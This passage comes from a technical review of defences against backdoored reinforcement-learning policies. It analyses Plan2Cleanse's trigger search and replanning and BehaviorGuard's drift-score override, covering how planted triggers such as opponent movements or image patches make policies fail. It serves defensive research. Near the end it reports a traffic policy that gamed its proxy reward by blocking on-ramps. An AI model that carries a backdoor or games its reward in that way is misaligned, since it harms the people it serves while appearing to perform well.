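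Each frame takes 50 queries to the policy and no simulation. Painting over cells can only reveal a patch that is already present in some of the frames, whereas in the robot contests the search can produce a trigger itself because it controls the opponent. A patch that crosses the border between two cells is harder to find, since hiding either cell removes only part of it.

### The gate

While the policy runs, the gate checks at every step whether the other agent's action lies in a dangerous region of the record. This check is a geometric comparison with stored actions, so it takes very little time. If the action is outside every dangerous region, the machine executes the policy's action unchanged. In Atari, the suspected patch location takes the place of the dangerous regions.

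The size of a dangerous region is not entirely clear. Voronoi cells fill the entire action space, so if the search tried only a few actions from a state, the cell around a trigger action could include many harmless ones. Chen and colleagues describe the test as checking proximity to verified trigger actions, which suggests a limit on distance, but their pseudocode doesn't include one.

The gate also needs the opponent's action before the machine acts. In the robot contests, both players act in the same time step. A program can read the opponent's torques from the simulator, but a physical robot would have to infer them from the opponent's movement, at least one step late. The phone network and Atari don't have this problem because the suspicious signal is part of the policy's own input.

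### The replanning search, line by line

Once the gate opens, the planner runs $N$ simulations and picks an action.

1. It copies the machine's current state into the simulator as the root, the starting point of every simulation.
2. In the first simulation, the Trojan policy chooses every action without any noise. This keeps the policy's own action among the candidates.
3. In each of the other simulations, the planner asks the Trojan policy for an action and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every component. It does this afresh at each of the early steps.
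4. At every step a default opponent policy, written $\pi^{\text{adv}}$, supplies the other agent's action. The simulator then returns the next state and the reward.
5. Beyond a set depth, the rollout threshold, the noise stops. The Trojan policy alone chooses the remaining actions up to the horizon, so it is also the tail policy.
6. The planner works backwards along the simulated path, replacing the running total $G$ with $r + \gamma G$ at each step. It stores the result as the value of the state and action at that step, unless a higher value is already there.
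7. The machine executes the root action with the highest stored value. At the next time step the gate runs again.

Each simulation therefore scores its first action by the same return as for the walking robot, $\sum_{j=1}^{H} \gamma^{j-1} r_j$, where $r_j$ is the Trojan agent's ordinary reward, no longer reversed. Chen and colleagues explain the rollout threshold as a compromise, since the planner mostly reproduces the Trojan policy with too little noise and its value estimates become unstable with too much.

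They publish a short and a full version of the pseudocode, which differ in two details. The short version adds noise in the first simulation as well, although the text says that the original action is always a candidate. With a threshold of 3, it also puts noise on only two steps, where the full version has at least three. The steps above follow the full version. The main settings were:

| Domain | Detection depth *T* | Simulations *N* | Rollout threshold | Horizon *H* |
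|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 10 | 500 | 3 | 5 |
| Ant | 60 | 500 | 3 | 5 |
| Phone network | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Pong | 1 | 30 | 1 | 20 |
| Breakout | 1 | 50 | 1 | 20 |

(Some of these disagree with the paper's own account of computing costs, which gives the two robots a horizon of four.)

As written, the procedure amounts to simulating 500 noisy variations of the policy's behaviour and keeping the best, which is very close to the simple baseline planner that Howell and colleagues built for teaching. Chen and colleagues call it a tree search, but the tree branches only at its root. Because the actions are continuous, two random draws of 17 torques are practically never identical, so each simulation starts with a new action and never returns to a state that an earlier one visited.

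Each candidate therefore gets just one rollout, which is enough if the simulator always gives the same result for the same actions. Kim, Lee and colleagues justify keeping the maximum by assuming such a deterministic environment. If the default opponent or the physics is random, the best score may come from luck. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that, in general, taking the maximum overestimates a state's value and taking the average underestimates it. If 500 candidates were equally good and their returns varied only by chance, the winner's score would on average be about three standard deviations too high. Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program avoided most of this problem by averaging many games for each move, but that multiplies the computation required.

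The return formula stops at step $H$, so it leaves out anything that happens later. The same omission made the stumbling robot's planner choose the lunge. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (2020) describes the more usual method, which adds an estimate of the remaining cost at the end of a truncated rollout. An operator with black-box access has no such estimate, so Plan2Cleanse in effect sets it to zero.

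*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) gives a bound on the error that truncation can cause, even if the search within the horizon is perfect:

$$\left|Q^*(s_0,a) - \tilde{Q}(s_0,a)\right| \le \gamma^H \,\lVert V^* - V_0 \rVert_\infty$$

Here $V_0$ is the value assumed at the end of the rollout and $V^*$ is the true optimal value. As in the bound for DMPS, the factor $\gamma^H$ shrinks slowly. If $V_0 = 0$ and the discount factor is 0.99 (assumed here, as Chen and colleagues don't state theirs), the possible error after Atari's 20 steps is still 82% of the largest value any state can have.

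### A worked example

Suppose two humanoids are running towards opposite finish lines, and the gate opens because the opponent bends its left arm in a way that matches a recorded trigger. In this small example, the planner runs three simulations instead of 500, with noise on the first three steps, a horizon of five and a discount factor of 0.9. The rewards are invented.

| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Return |
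|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the policy's own action | 6 | 5 | 2 | fallen | fallen | 12.12 |
| B, with noise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 17.78 |
| C, with noise | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 19.48 |

For candidate C, the planner starts from the last reward and works backwards. It gets 5, then 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5, then 13.55, then 17.195, and finally 4 + 0.9 × 17.195, which is about 19.48. C has the highest return, so the robot executes C's first set of torques and discards the rest.

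Which action looks best depends on the length of the rollout. The policy's own action leads after one step, B leads after three, and C leads only in longer rollouts. In B, the reward drops at steps 4 and 5, when the Trojan policy chooses actions without added noise. The noisy actions may have left the robot badly balanced, or the Trojan policy may have spoiled a good recovery. The planner uses only the total reward, so it treats both cases alike.

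### Analysis: candidates stay close to the suspect action

The next three points are inferences from the algorithm, not results that Chen and colleagues report.

Every candidate starts from the output of a policy that the operator no longer trusts. With noise of 0.1, about 95% of the samples for any one joint lie within 0.2 of the suspect torque. Small corrections are easy to find this way, but corrections that need several joints to change together are harder to find. If a recovery requires changing the torque by at least 0.1 in the right direction at each of three joints, about one sample in 250 does so on the first step, and the chance that at least one of 499 noisy candidates does so is about 86%. That chance drops to 5% with five joints and to roughly one in 5,000 with eight.

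Repeated replanning helps somewhat, because the robot can make part of the correction now and part on the next step. But each new search is centred on the Trojan policy's output in the new state, which keeps pulling the candidates back towards that output.

There is decent evidence that sampling actions around a policy helps when the policy is merely imperfect. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, using a learned simulator and a policy that was far from perfect on its own. Planning improved on the policy significantly, and moderate noise and longer horizons gave the best results. More noise would have lost the benefit of the policy's guidance. But that policy had learned from attempts at the task. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the triggered network imitates a policy that they trained to lose as quickly as possible,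 and there is no general reason to expect good actions to lie close to the bad actions of such a policy.

### Analysis: the tail policy may already be triggered

Bertsekas's proof guarantees only that rollouts do no worse than the base policy. If the base policy has learned to fall over, a rollout policy that falls over slightly later still satisfies the guarantee. Plan2Cleanse has an equally low standard of comparison, and its horizon is too short to meet the proof's conditions.

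Whether the tail policy is triggered in simulation depends on whether the simulation copies the recurrent network's memory along with the robot's position. If it does, the simulated policy will keep failing just as the real one would. The rollouts are then accurate, but a good first action may score poorly because the tail policy undoes it, as in Li and Bertsekas's example of a base policy that always returns to state 1. If the network instead starts with an empty memory, the tail policy may behave normally in simulation while the real policy keeps failing, in which case the scores will be too high. The pseudocode passes only the simulated state to the policy, which fits either reading because Chen and colleagues define the state to include the trigger's status.

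A short horizon limits how much a triggered tail policy can distort the scores. With a threshold of 3 and a horizon of 5, the tail policy controls only the last two steps. The losing policy that Wang and colleagues trained took much longer than five steps to fail, needing 54 on average in the humanoid race and 223 in the Ant race. Guo and colleagues found it hard to recognise a triggered policy from its first step, and recommended looking at its accumulated reward after about 40 steps.

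But this also means the planner simulates very little of the failure it is supposed to prevent. Five steps are enough to show that one action tips the robot over while another keeps it upright, but they are unlikely to show that an action will lead to a fall 50 steps later. The override may therefore act only when the robot is already unsteady.

Image patches should cause less trouble. Chen and colleagues treat a patch as a trigger that lasts a single step, so an Atari policy with a patch backdoor should play normally if the simulated frames contain no patch. It may therefore be a good tail policy even though its current action is wrong.

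### Analysis: the simulated opponent may differ from the real one

The simulator can have perfect physics and still predict the wrong future, because it has to guess what the other agent will do. Wang and colleagues use a standard construction that shows why. If the second player follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$, the game reduces to a problem for one player, with a new transition rule

$$T_1(s,a_1) = T(s,a_1,a_2), \quad a_2 \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid s).$$

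The opponent's policy is now part of the dynamics, so a wrong guess about the opponent has the same effect as a wrong model of how the state changes.

Chen and colleagues don't specify the default opponent. The choice matters because the planner runs only when the real opponent seems to be performing a trigger, which is when a model of ordinary play is most likely to be wrong. Their formal goal is to maximise the return given the attacker's known trigger sequence, but the pseudocode uses the default opponent. Replaying the rest of the recorded trigger would match that goal better during a real attack but worse during a false alarm.

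In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the trigger was an opponent standing still, so a planner that simulates a motionless opponent by default would keep showing the trigger to its own tail policy. Even a harmless default doesn't guarantee a normal tail policy, since Guo and colleagues found that an already triggered agent did worse than a clean one against an opponent that stood still or moved at random.

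The mismatch matters more when the robots are close together. Two robots several metres apart can hardly affect each other within five steps, but once they are in contact, a wrong guess about the opponent can change which action the planner picks. Suppose that candidate C in the worked example is a sidestep, and the real opponent moves into the robot's path and knocks it over after two steps. C then earns 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 instead of 19.48, less than the 12.12 that the planner predicted for the policy's own action. However, Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts also used the wrong opponent and still produced large gains. Chen and colleagues argue that comparing actions over short rollouts generally works despite moderate simulator errors.

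### Rare overrides and long runs

Frequent switching between two controllers can make a machine behave erratically, as the driving experiment by Zhou and colleagues showed. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why Plan2Cleanse should avoid this. First, the planner runs only when the gate detects a trigger. The original policy acts unchanged during normal operation, so errors from repeated overrides cannot accumulate. Second, replanning does not update the policy's parameters, and the original policy resumes control once the system returns to a normal state. Retraining methods can gradually shift a policy's behaviour with each update. Chen and colleagues also report no loss of performance over long runs in any of their three test domains.

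Overrides don't change the policy's weights, because nothing updates them, but they do change the robot's physical state, which carries over from one step to the next. An override that leaves the robot upright but facing the wrong way has consequences long after the planner has stopped. If the policy is recurrent, its hidden state also carries information from past observations, including those of situations that arose only because of an override.

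The handover back to the policy is the weaker part. The gate monitors the opponent's actions, which an override doesn't change, so the opponent can still complete the trigger and the Trojan policy still observes it. Chen and colleagues say that replanning prevents the backdoor from activating, but if the policy remembers the trigger, replanning would more plausibly counteract the backdoor's effects. If the opponent then returns to ordinary play, the gate hands control back to a policy that may still be in its failing mode. The gate may stay open for part of this period, because the accepted sequences in the record can include actions that came after the trigger, but only as long as the real opponent's behaviour resembles them.

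Finally, the attacker partly determines how rare the overrides are. An opponent that keeps repeating the trigger can hold the gate open for most of a contest. A planner with a five-step horizon then controls the robot almost continuously, and the first of the two reasons no longer applies.

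## Plan2Cleanse: what it recovered in tests and what it cost

Chen and colleagues tested Plan2Cleanse on backdoors they had planted themselves, so they knew each real trigger. For the two robot races and the phone network, they trained ten Trojan policies per environment on 2,000 normal episodes and 500 poisoned ones. Some triggers were movements they had designed, and others were random stretches of an opponent's actions. For Atari, they used a published attack to plant image patches.

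### The robot races

In the Humanoid race, two robots run towards opposite finish lines, and the opponent performs the trigger on the way. Against this opponent, a benign policy (one with no backdoor) won 47.0% of the time. The Trojan policy won 34.7% of the time without replanning and 53.3% with it.

The comparison method was PolicyCleanse, by Guo and colleagues, which repairs the network instead of overriding it. It starts from recordings of the Trojan policy failing. For each recorded state, it searches by trial and error in the simulator for the action that gives the highest return from that point on, and replaces the original action with it. The network then learns to imitate the corrected recordings, mixed with recordings of normal play so that it keeps its ordinary skills. Like Plan2Cleanse, PolicyCleanse searches for better actions in a simulator, but it does so before deployment,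 and it only works if the operator can change the network's weights. In the Humanoid race, PolicyCleanse raised the win rate to 39.7%.

PolicyCleanse might have done better with more data. Chen and colleagues trained it on only 50,000 state-action pairs, to keep its simulator use comparable with their own. Guo and colleagues had collected 100,000 whole trajectories of normal play for their Humanoid games, and even a short race contains dozens of these pairs.

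In the Ant race, PolicyCleanse did better than replanning (40.3% against 31.3%). Chen and colleagues call their result slightly lower and say the trigger's effects in Ant are subtler and more spread out. The short rollouts may be part of the reason, because if the damage builds up slowly, five simulated steps may contain too little of it to separate a good candidate from a bad one.

Chen and colleagues don't say how many races they ran, so it is hard to tell how far to trust these differences. The six win rates above all end in .0, .3 or .7, as they would with 300 races per rate (such as 100 races for each of three Trojan policies). If that guess is right, each rate has a standard error of just under 3 points. Replanning's lead over the undefended humanoid is then more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. PolicyCleanse's lead in Ant is a little over two standard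 errors. Replanning's lead over the benign humanoid is about one and a half, which could easily be chance.

### Why the defended policy might beat the benign one

A defence that only cancelled the backdoor would bring the Trojan humanoid back to about 47%. The other six points, if real, probably come from the planning itself. The benign policy acts without lookahead, whereas the defended policy's planner tries 500 variations before the robot moves. Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts made backgammon networks much stronger even though there was no backdoor to correct. Chen and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as evidence that replanning stabilises the robot as well as removing the backdoor's effects.

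This makes the total gain of 18.6 points hard to interpret, because the win rates fit two explanations. Replanning may add about 12 points by cancelling the backdoor completely and another six by improving play in general. Or it may add 15 points to any humanoid policy, backdoored or not, and leave most of the backdoor's damage in place.

Giving the benign policy the same planner, with the gate opening at the same moments, would separate them. Chen and colleagues didn't run this control. They compared the benign policy, the undefended Trojan policy, and the Trojan policy under each of the two defences, so only a Trojan policy had a planner. It would also have helped to run the planner on the Trojan policy against an opponent that never performs the trigger.

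The source of the improvement matters for predicting whether the method will work elsewhere, though an operator who only wants the robot to win more races may not care about it. If most of the gain comes from the planner's general skill, replanning should help less with a policy that is already very good at its task, because the planner's extra skill might not make up for the damage a backdoor does. In the phone network and the Atari games, the defended policies did not beat normal performance.

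### The phone network

Chen and colleagues sorted the network's Trojan policies by responsiveness, meaning how often the trigger works. The trigger works almost every time in the high group, moderately often in the moderate group, and rarely in the minimal group.

The benign policy averaged a data rate of 12.1 GB/s. With replanning, the Trojan policies stayed above 11.5 GB/s in the moderate and minimal groups, at least 95% of the benign rate. PolicyCleanse also improved on the undefended policies but recovered less than replanning, and the gap widened as responsiveness decreased.

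The minimal group is a less demanding test of the override than it may seem, because a trigger that rarely works does little damage on average and so leaves less to recover. The average is also a poor measure of harm to individual users, since an attack that disconnects one user of a large network may hardly change the average data rate.

### Image patches in Atari

In the two Atari games, Chen and colleagues ended each episode of Pong at the first point, so the score lies between −1 and 1, and cut Breakout off after 550 steps. The patch appeared in a quarter of the frames in Pong and a fifth in Breakout.

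The Plan2Cleanse paper compares its method with three existing defences, each of which needs clean data. *Provable Defense Against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a filter that alters the network's input without changing the network. The filter uses a small number of interactions with a clean environment to learn which directions of variation are safe, then projects every observation onto them. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) removes backdoors from a finished policy by fine-tuning it in a clean environment. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, reconstructs the trigger pattern and then retrains the network.

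| Defence | Pong, with patch | Pong, clean | Breakout, with patch | Breakout, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |
| Provable Defense | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |

Assuming every Pong episode ended in a point, the undefended policy won about 52% of them with the patch present, and replanning raised this to 97.5%. In Breakout, the patch lowered the score by 6.68 points, and replanning recovered 4.25 of them, a little under two thirds. The differences between Plan2Cleanse, the filter and BIRD in Pong are too small to rank them.

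Plan2Cleanse scores best on clean frames because its gate stays shut and leaves the original policy in control. This is good evidence that the gate raises few false alarms in these games, but it doesn't show how good the planner is.

The comparison does not include SHINE, a 2024 method that reconstructs the patch and retrains the policy. Like Plan2Cleanse, SHINE needs no clean data. Chen and colleagues ran its official code and exchanged emails with its first author, but could not reproduce the published results.

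They also varied the patch in Pong. Against patches of 4 by 4 pixels, replanning scored 0.950 for a solid square, 0.973 for an equals sign, 0.880 for a checkerboard and 0.787 for a cross. The cross result varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.151), and the policy with the cross backdoor scored only 0.940 even on clean frames. Size had a clearer effect. Replanning scored 0.993 against a 3 by 3 square and 0.753 against a 5 by 5 square. (The paper says that its main comparison used the 3 by 3 square, but the Pong scores there match those for 4 by 4.)

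In a separate test on 1,000 frames, a tenth of them with a patch, 70% of the votes for the cross went to the right cell, compared with 71% for the equals sign, the shape replanning did best against. Trouble locating the patch therefore does not explain the weak result for the cross. A 5 by 5 patch is more likely than a smaller one to straddle two grid cells, which could make it harder to find, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

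Plan2Cleanse doesn't test an override that would need less computation. Once the search has located the patch, the program could keep the cell containing it painted over during play and execute whatever action the policy then chooses. This would take one policy query per step and no simulator. The Atari results therefore show that replanning can correct a patch backdoor, but not that correcting one requires a planner.

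### Triggers that the search misses

All these gains depend on the offline search, because a trigger it misses never starts an override. Chen and colleagues measured the search by its detection rate, the share of 500 random seeds for which it found at least one valid trigger within 1,000 episodes. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, including the starting situation.

| Search method | Humanoid | Ant | Network, high | Network, moderate | Network, minimal |
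|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.735 |
| PolicyCleanse | 0.609 | 0.595 | 0.949 | 0.484 | 0.121 |
| Random actions | 0.030 | 0.586 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

Plan2Cleanse has a large advantage over PolicyCleanse everywhere except in the most responsive network group, where the two are about equal. Random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse in Ant, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the Ant body has so few ways to move that random actions sometimes hit on a trigger. Random search's detection rate of 0.586 over 1,000 episodes supports this explanation. It means that roughly one random sequence in 1,100 passed the acceptance test, far more than the one in 30,000 expected from a bell curve.

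To see what a miss costs, let $d$ be the probability that the search has found the trigger, $W_1$ the win rate with replanning and $W_0$ the win rate without it. If the gate works whenever the search has succeeded, the average win rate is

$$W = d\,W_1 + (1-d)\,W_0.$$

In the Humanoid race, where $d$ is 0.997, this gives 53.2%, nearly the full benefit. If humanoid triggers were as hard to find as those of the least responsive network policies, it would give 48.4%. An operator with only one policy doesn't get this average, because that policy is either protected or it isn't. If the search finds no trigger, the operator can't tell whether the policy is clean or has a well-hidden one.

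Repeating the search with different seeds should help a lot. When Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on 50 Trojan policies, a single seed found the backdoor about 80% of the time in three of their games, and three seeds were enough to find all of them. If runs were independent, three runs with a detection rate of 0.735 would all fail only 2% of the time, but runs on the same policy are unlikely to be fully independent. The detection rate for the minimal network group has a standard deviation of 0.178, which suggests that some triggers are much harder to find than others, and repetition helps least with those.

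Detection also depended on how far the devices were from the base station. For distant devices, the detection rate was 0.72 with Plan2Cleanse and 0.40 with PolicyCleanse. Detection was harder for devices close to the station because their strong ordinary signals masked the trigger's effect, and the two methods did about equally well there.

Even a successful search may not record the exact trigger that the attacker will use. Chen and colleagues compared one real trigger per environment with 100 sequences their search had recovered and 100 sequences of normal behaviour. The recovered sequences were only moderately closer to the real trigger. Their average straight-line distance from it was 2.5 in Humanoid, compared with 3.7 for normal sequences, and 1.9 in Ant, compared with 2.4. A gate therefore needs a fairly wide tolerance to recognise the real trigger from the recorded one, and a wider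 tolerance raises the risk of false alarms. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the gate opened during the attacks, so it is unclear how many of the remaining losses happened because the planner chose badly and how many because it never started.

### How far ahead to look, and how much noise to add

Chen and colleagues varied the planner's two main settings in the Humanoid race. Lengthening the horizon *H* increased the gain in win rate quickly at first but made little difference from four steps onwards, so they conclude that a shallow lookahead is enough. Results in Ant were similar, and even very short horizons worked in the network.

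The levelling-off is weaker evidence for short planning than it seems. If the rollout threshold stays at 3, lengthening the rollout from five steps to ten only adds five more steps of the Trojan policy, which may be making the agent fall. Those steps may well give the planner little useful information. A planner that controlled all ten steps might do better, or it might need far more than 500 simulations to find anything useful among so many combinations of torques. The test used a fixed budget, so it doesn't show which is true.

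The rollout threshold worked best at around 3 to 5, between copying the Trojan policy too closely and adding too much noise.

The kind of noise also affected the results. In the standard settings, the planner draws fresh noise at every step, so a joint may be pushed one way and then back. Chen and colleagues also tried Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which part of each deviation carries over to the next step, so a joint tends to keep moving in the same direction for a while. Averaged over three Trojan policies, this noise did better in Humanoid, while independent noise did better in Ant. The Humanoid result is consistent with the concern that small independent changes rarely add up to a coordinated recovery in a body with 17 powered joints. Changing the noise could therefore improve on the standard Humanoid settings.

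The offline search was less sensitive to its settings, and its detection rate stayed high across a broad range of search depths and probabilities of trying a completely new action. The tests with noisy and sparse rewards also measured only detection, not whether the override would still choose good actions.

### What an override costs

The paper gives two accounts of how much simulation each override takes, and they disagree.

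| Task | Simulations × horizon, in the table of settings | Simulations × horizon, in the account of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid and Ant | 500 × 5 = 2,500 steps | 500 × 4 = 2,000 steps |
| Phone network | 10 × 5 = 50 steps | 50 × 1 = 50 steps |
| Pong | 30 × 20 = 600 steps | 50 × 20 = 1,000 steps |
| Breakout | 50 × 20 = 1,000 steps | 30 × 20 = 600 steps |

The difference is minor for the robots, since the gains level off at four steps. The figures for the two Atari games seem to have been swapped. The network discrepancy is the most important, even though both versions come to 50 steps, because with a horizon of one the planner compares only the immediate reward of each action. Chen and colleagues have made their code public, so readers can check which settings it uses.

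Chen and colleagues report how long an override takes only for the network task. It averaged 26.1 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 6.9, on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-13700K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. The control loop is part of O-RAN, an open architecture for mobile networks, and has a time budget of between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The latency fits most of that range but not the fastest loops, although Chen and colleagues describe it as well within the budget. The planner would be too slow for a controller that has to act every 10 milliseconds, and if the times follow a bell curve, a controller with a 30-millisecond deadline would miss it about three times in ten.

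Each override takes far more simulation for the robots. The rough estimate of 7.5 milliseconds for 2,000 simulated steps was for one humanoid. The race has two, which roughly doubles the work, and with a horizon of five the physics alone would take about 19 milliseconds on one processor thread. That is more than the 15 milliseconds between actions in the Gymnasium task, even without queries to the policy's network. The simulations are independent, so several processor cores could share them, but without a measurement it's unclear whether the Humanoid defence could run at the speed of a real robot.

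Retraining has the opposite pattern of costs, because the operator pays once and the repaired policy then runs at its normal speed. PolicyCleanse's 50,000 training pairs in the robot tasks correspond to only 25 overrides of 2,000 simulated steps. In the network, its 1,000 pairs correspond to 20 overrides. An attacker who keeps the gate open for longer than that makes replanning the more expensive defence in simulator steps, and the cost continues for as long as the attack does. (Simulator steps leave out the time spent updating the network. Guo and colleagues report close to two hours of parallel computation to repair one policy.)

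Finding the triggers requires separate simulation, and Plan2Cleanse seems to need much less of it than PolicyCleanse. Chen and colleagues report an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger in Humanoid, against 765 for PolicyCleanse, and 384 against 1,296 in Ant. The Humanoid figure is surprisingly low. With a search depth of ten, 46 steps are fewer than five complete sequences, yet random search usually failed to find a trigger in 1,000 episodes. This may be because the average includes the many further triggers that the search finds quickly after the first, in which case finding the first takes considerably more than 46 steps.

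## BehaviorGuard: overriding a policy without a simulator

Plan2Cleanse uses a simulator to search for triggers before deployment and to try out replacement actions while the policy runs. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does both jobs without a simulator. It monitors the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. If these stay unusual for several steps, it substitutes an action recorded earlier in normal play. BehaviorGuard does not predict the outcomes of actions, so its results give some idea of how much simulation improves an override.

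BehaviorGuard needs the policy's action probabilities, whereas Plan2Cleanse needs only the chosen actions. BehaviorGuard also needs records of clean runs, in which no trigger appeared. It doesn't need the policy's weights or a list of triggers.

### The drift score

A backdoored network has to switch reliably to the planted behaviour when the trigger appears. Yu and colleagues found that this requirement distorts the network's action probabilities, to some extent even when there is no trigger. They measure the distortion with a behavioural drift score. For a policy with $K$ possible actions, the score $D$ at a given time step is half the sum of the squared deviations $z_k$:

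$$D = \frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2}{2}, \qquad z_k = \frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of action $k$ at that step, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of that probability over the clean runs. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sigma_k$ makes a change count for more when the action's probability normally varies little.

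Suppose a paddle game has three actions, with these invented numbers:

| | Up | Down | Stay | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| Clean standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Ordinary step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Step with the trigger | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 27.6 |

On the step with the trigger, the three probabilities lie 1.75, 1.75 and 7 standard deviations from their averages. The squares add up to 55.1, and half of that is 27.6.

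The clean averages pool all steps regardless of what was happening in the game, so the score doesn't measure whether an action suits the current state. If a backdoor made the policy favour Up while the ball was heading for the bottom of the screen, with the same action probabilities as in the ordinary step, the score would still be 1.1.

### From a flagged step to a replaced action

BehaviorGuard flags a step if its drift score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores in the clean runs. This threshold flags one clean step in 20, so the gate opens only when the current step and the four before it are all flagged. If flags on clean steps were independent, five in a row would occur about three times in ten million. False alarms are probably more common than that, because an unusual but harmless situation can last for several steps.

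While the gate is open, BehaviorGuard replaces each of the policy's actions with probability 0.5. The replacement is a reference action stored for that time step, normally the most common action at that step in the clean runs. When the stored list runs out, BehaviorGuard starts again from the beginning of the list. In Yu and colleagues' tests, replacement probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5 clearly improved the scores, and higher ones added little.

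In the paddle game, suppose the threshold is 4 and the trigger appears at step 101 and stays on the screen. The policy's actions at steps 101 to 104 go ahead unchanged. The gate opens at step 105. If the stored action for that step is Up, the paddle moves up with probability 0.5, wherever the ball is. If the attack lasts 20 steps, the policy still executes 12 of its 20 chosen actions on average.

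This delay may be acceptable in a game but too long for a fast vehicle. The car approaching the lorry at 20 metres per second would travel 8 metres in four steps, and braking even one step late led to a collision.

### How much performance it recovered

Yu and colleagues tested the defence in four Atari games, three contests between simulated robots and two cooperative tasks. Three of the results, averaged over 1,000 rounds each, were:

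| Task | No trigger, undefended | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (score) | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Pong (score) | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Run-To-Goal Ants (win rate) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard did not visibly reduce performance when there was no trigger. With the defence running, the clean scores were 465.2 in Breakout and 18.5 in Pong, and the Ants win rate was 49.4%.

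The defended policy beat clean performance in the two Atari games, which is hard to explain. A planner can improve on the policy it corrects by comparing the consequences of actions, but BehaviorGuard doesn't compare them, and its replacement actions ignore the state. In Breakout, the defended policy scored higher with the trigger than without it. Yu and colleagues attribute scores above the clean level to "regularization effects" but don't test this explanation. They also don't try random replacement actions, which would show whether the recorded actions matter or whether interrupting the planted behaviour is enough.

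The Breakout figure also depends, though only slightly, on the quantile setting. According to the supplement, 517.8 came from a quantile of 0.97, while the stated standard of 0.95 produced 508.9.

In Ants, the drift statistics described above restored only a little over half of the win rate lost to the attack, bringing it to 36.0%. The full recovery also required the density change rate, which measures how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes from one step to the next. The drift score works less well in contests because a clean policy's behaviour already varies with its opponent's. In Sumo, the backdoored policy's scores were more concentrated than the clean policy's, so there were fewer unusually high scores for a gate to detect.

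It is also unclear how the method works on Ants. The formula sums over a list of separate actions, but an Ant's actions are continuous torques. Yu and colleagues describe these contests as continuous-action tests, yet list extending the method to continuous-action policies as future work.

These figures cannot be ranked against Plan2Cleanse's, because the two teams trained their Trojan policies differently and used different test settings. For example, Chen and colleagues used shortened Breakout episodes, in which the clean score was only 22.93. Such differences greatly affected the results for the *Provable Defense* filter, which both teams tested. With the trigger present in Breakout, the filter reached 94% of the clean score in Chen and colleagues' tests and 50% in Yu and colleagues'.

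How long the trigger lasts also matters. In the Plan2Cleanse tests, the patch appeared in a quarter of the Pong frames. If those frames were scattered at random and only they raised the drift score, the five flags in a row required for BehaviorGuard to intervene would occur at only about one step in 1,000.

BehaviorGuard's clearest advantage is that it adds little running time. Running 1,000 episodes took 16.22 minutes with the defence and 13.75 minutes without it, an increase of 18%. Recording the clean baseline took another 18.81 minutes, but the operator does this only once. With the *Provable Defense* filter, the same 1,000 episodes took 1.29 hours.

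### When the reward does not register the harm

A defence that looks for falling rewards can miss an attack that leaves rewards looking normal. Yu and colleagues tested this with a published attack that limits how much the planted behaviour disturbs the reward signal. They compared BehaviorGuard with BIRD (by Xuan Chen and colleagues) and *SHINE* (2024), two retraining defences that they classify as relying on reward anomalies.

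Their measure is the mitigation rate, the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. Yu and colleagues give the definition only in words, but this formula reproduces their average of 1.054 for BehaviorGuard over the nine standard tasks.

| Defence | Standard attacks | Rewards look normal | Sequential trigger, one agent | Sequential trigger, cooperating agents |
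|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 0.883 | 0.641 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| SHINE | 1.074 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| BehaviorGuard | 1.054 | 1.090 | 0.981 | 0.953 |

SHINE did slightly better than BehaviorGuard on standard attacks but lost about a third of its recovery when the rewards looked normal. BehaviorGuard lost none, as expected, because its gate doesn't use the reward.

However, the harm in this test was partly visible, because the mitigation rate is calculated from scores and win rates, which the attack must have lowered. Looking for reward anomalies still failed to find the backdoor. If an attack did harm that the score left out altogether, the mitigation rate could not show whether any defence had repaired it.

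Such harm is plausible because a reward is often only a stand-in for what the operator wants. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of other vehicles. The operator wants short journeys, but the reward is average speed. A policy trained on that reward learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The policy scored about 25 times worse on the true objective, total commuting time, than a policy modelled on human driving.

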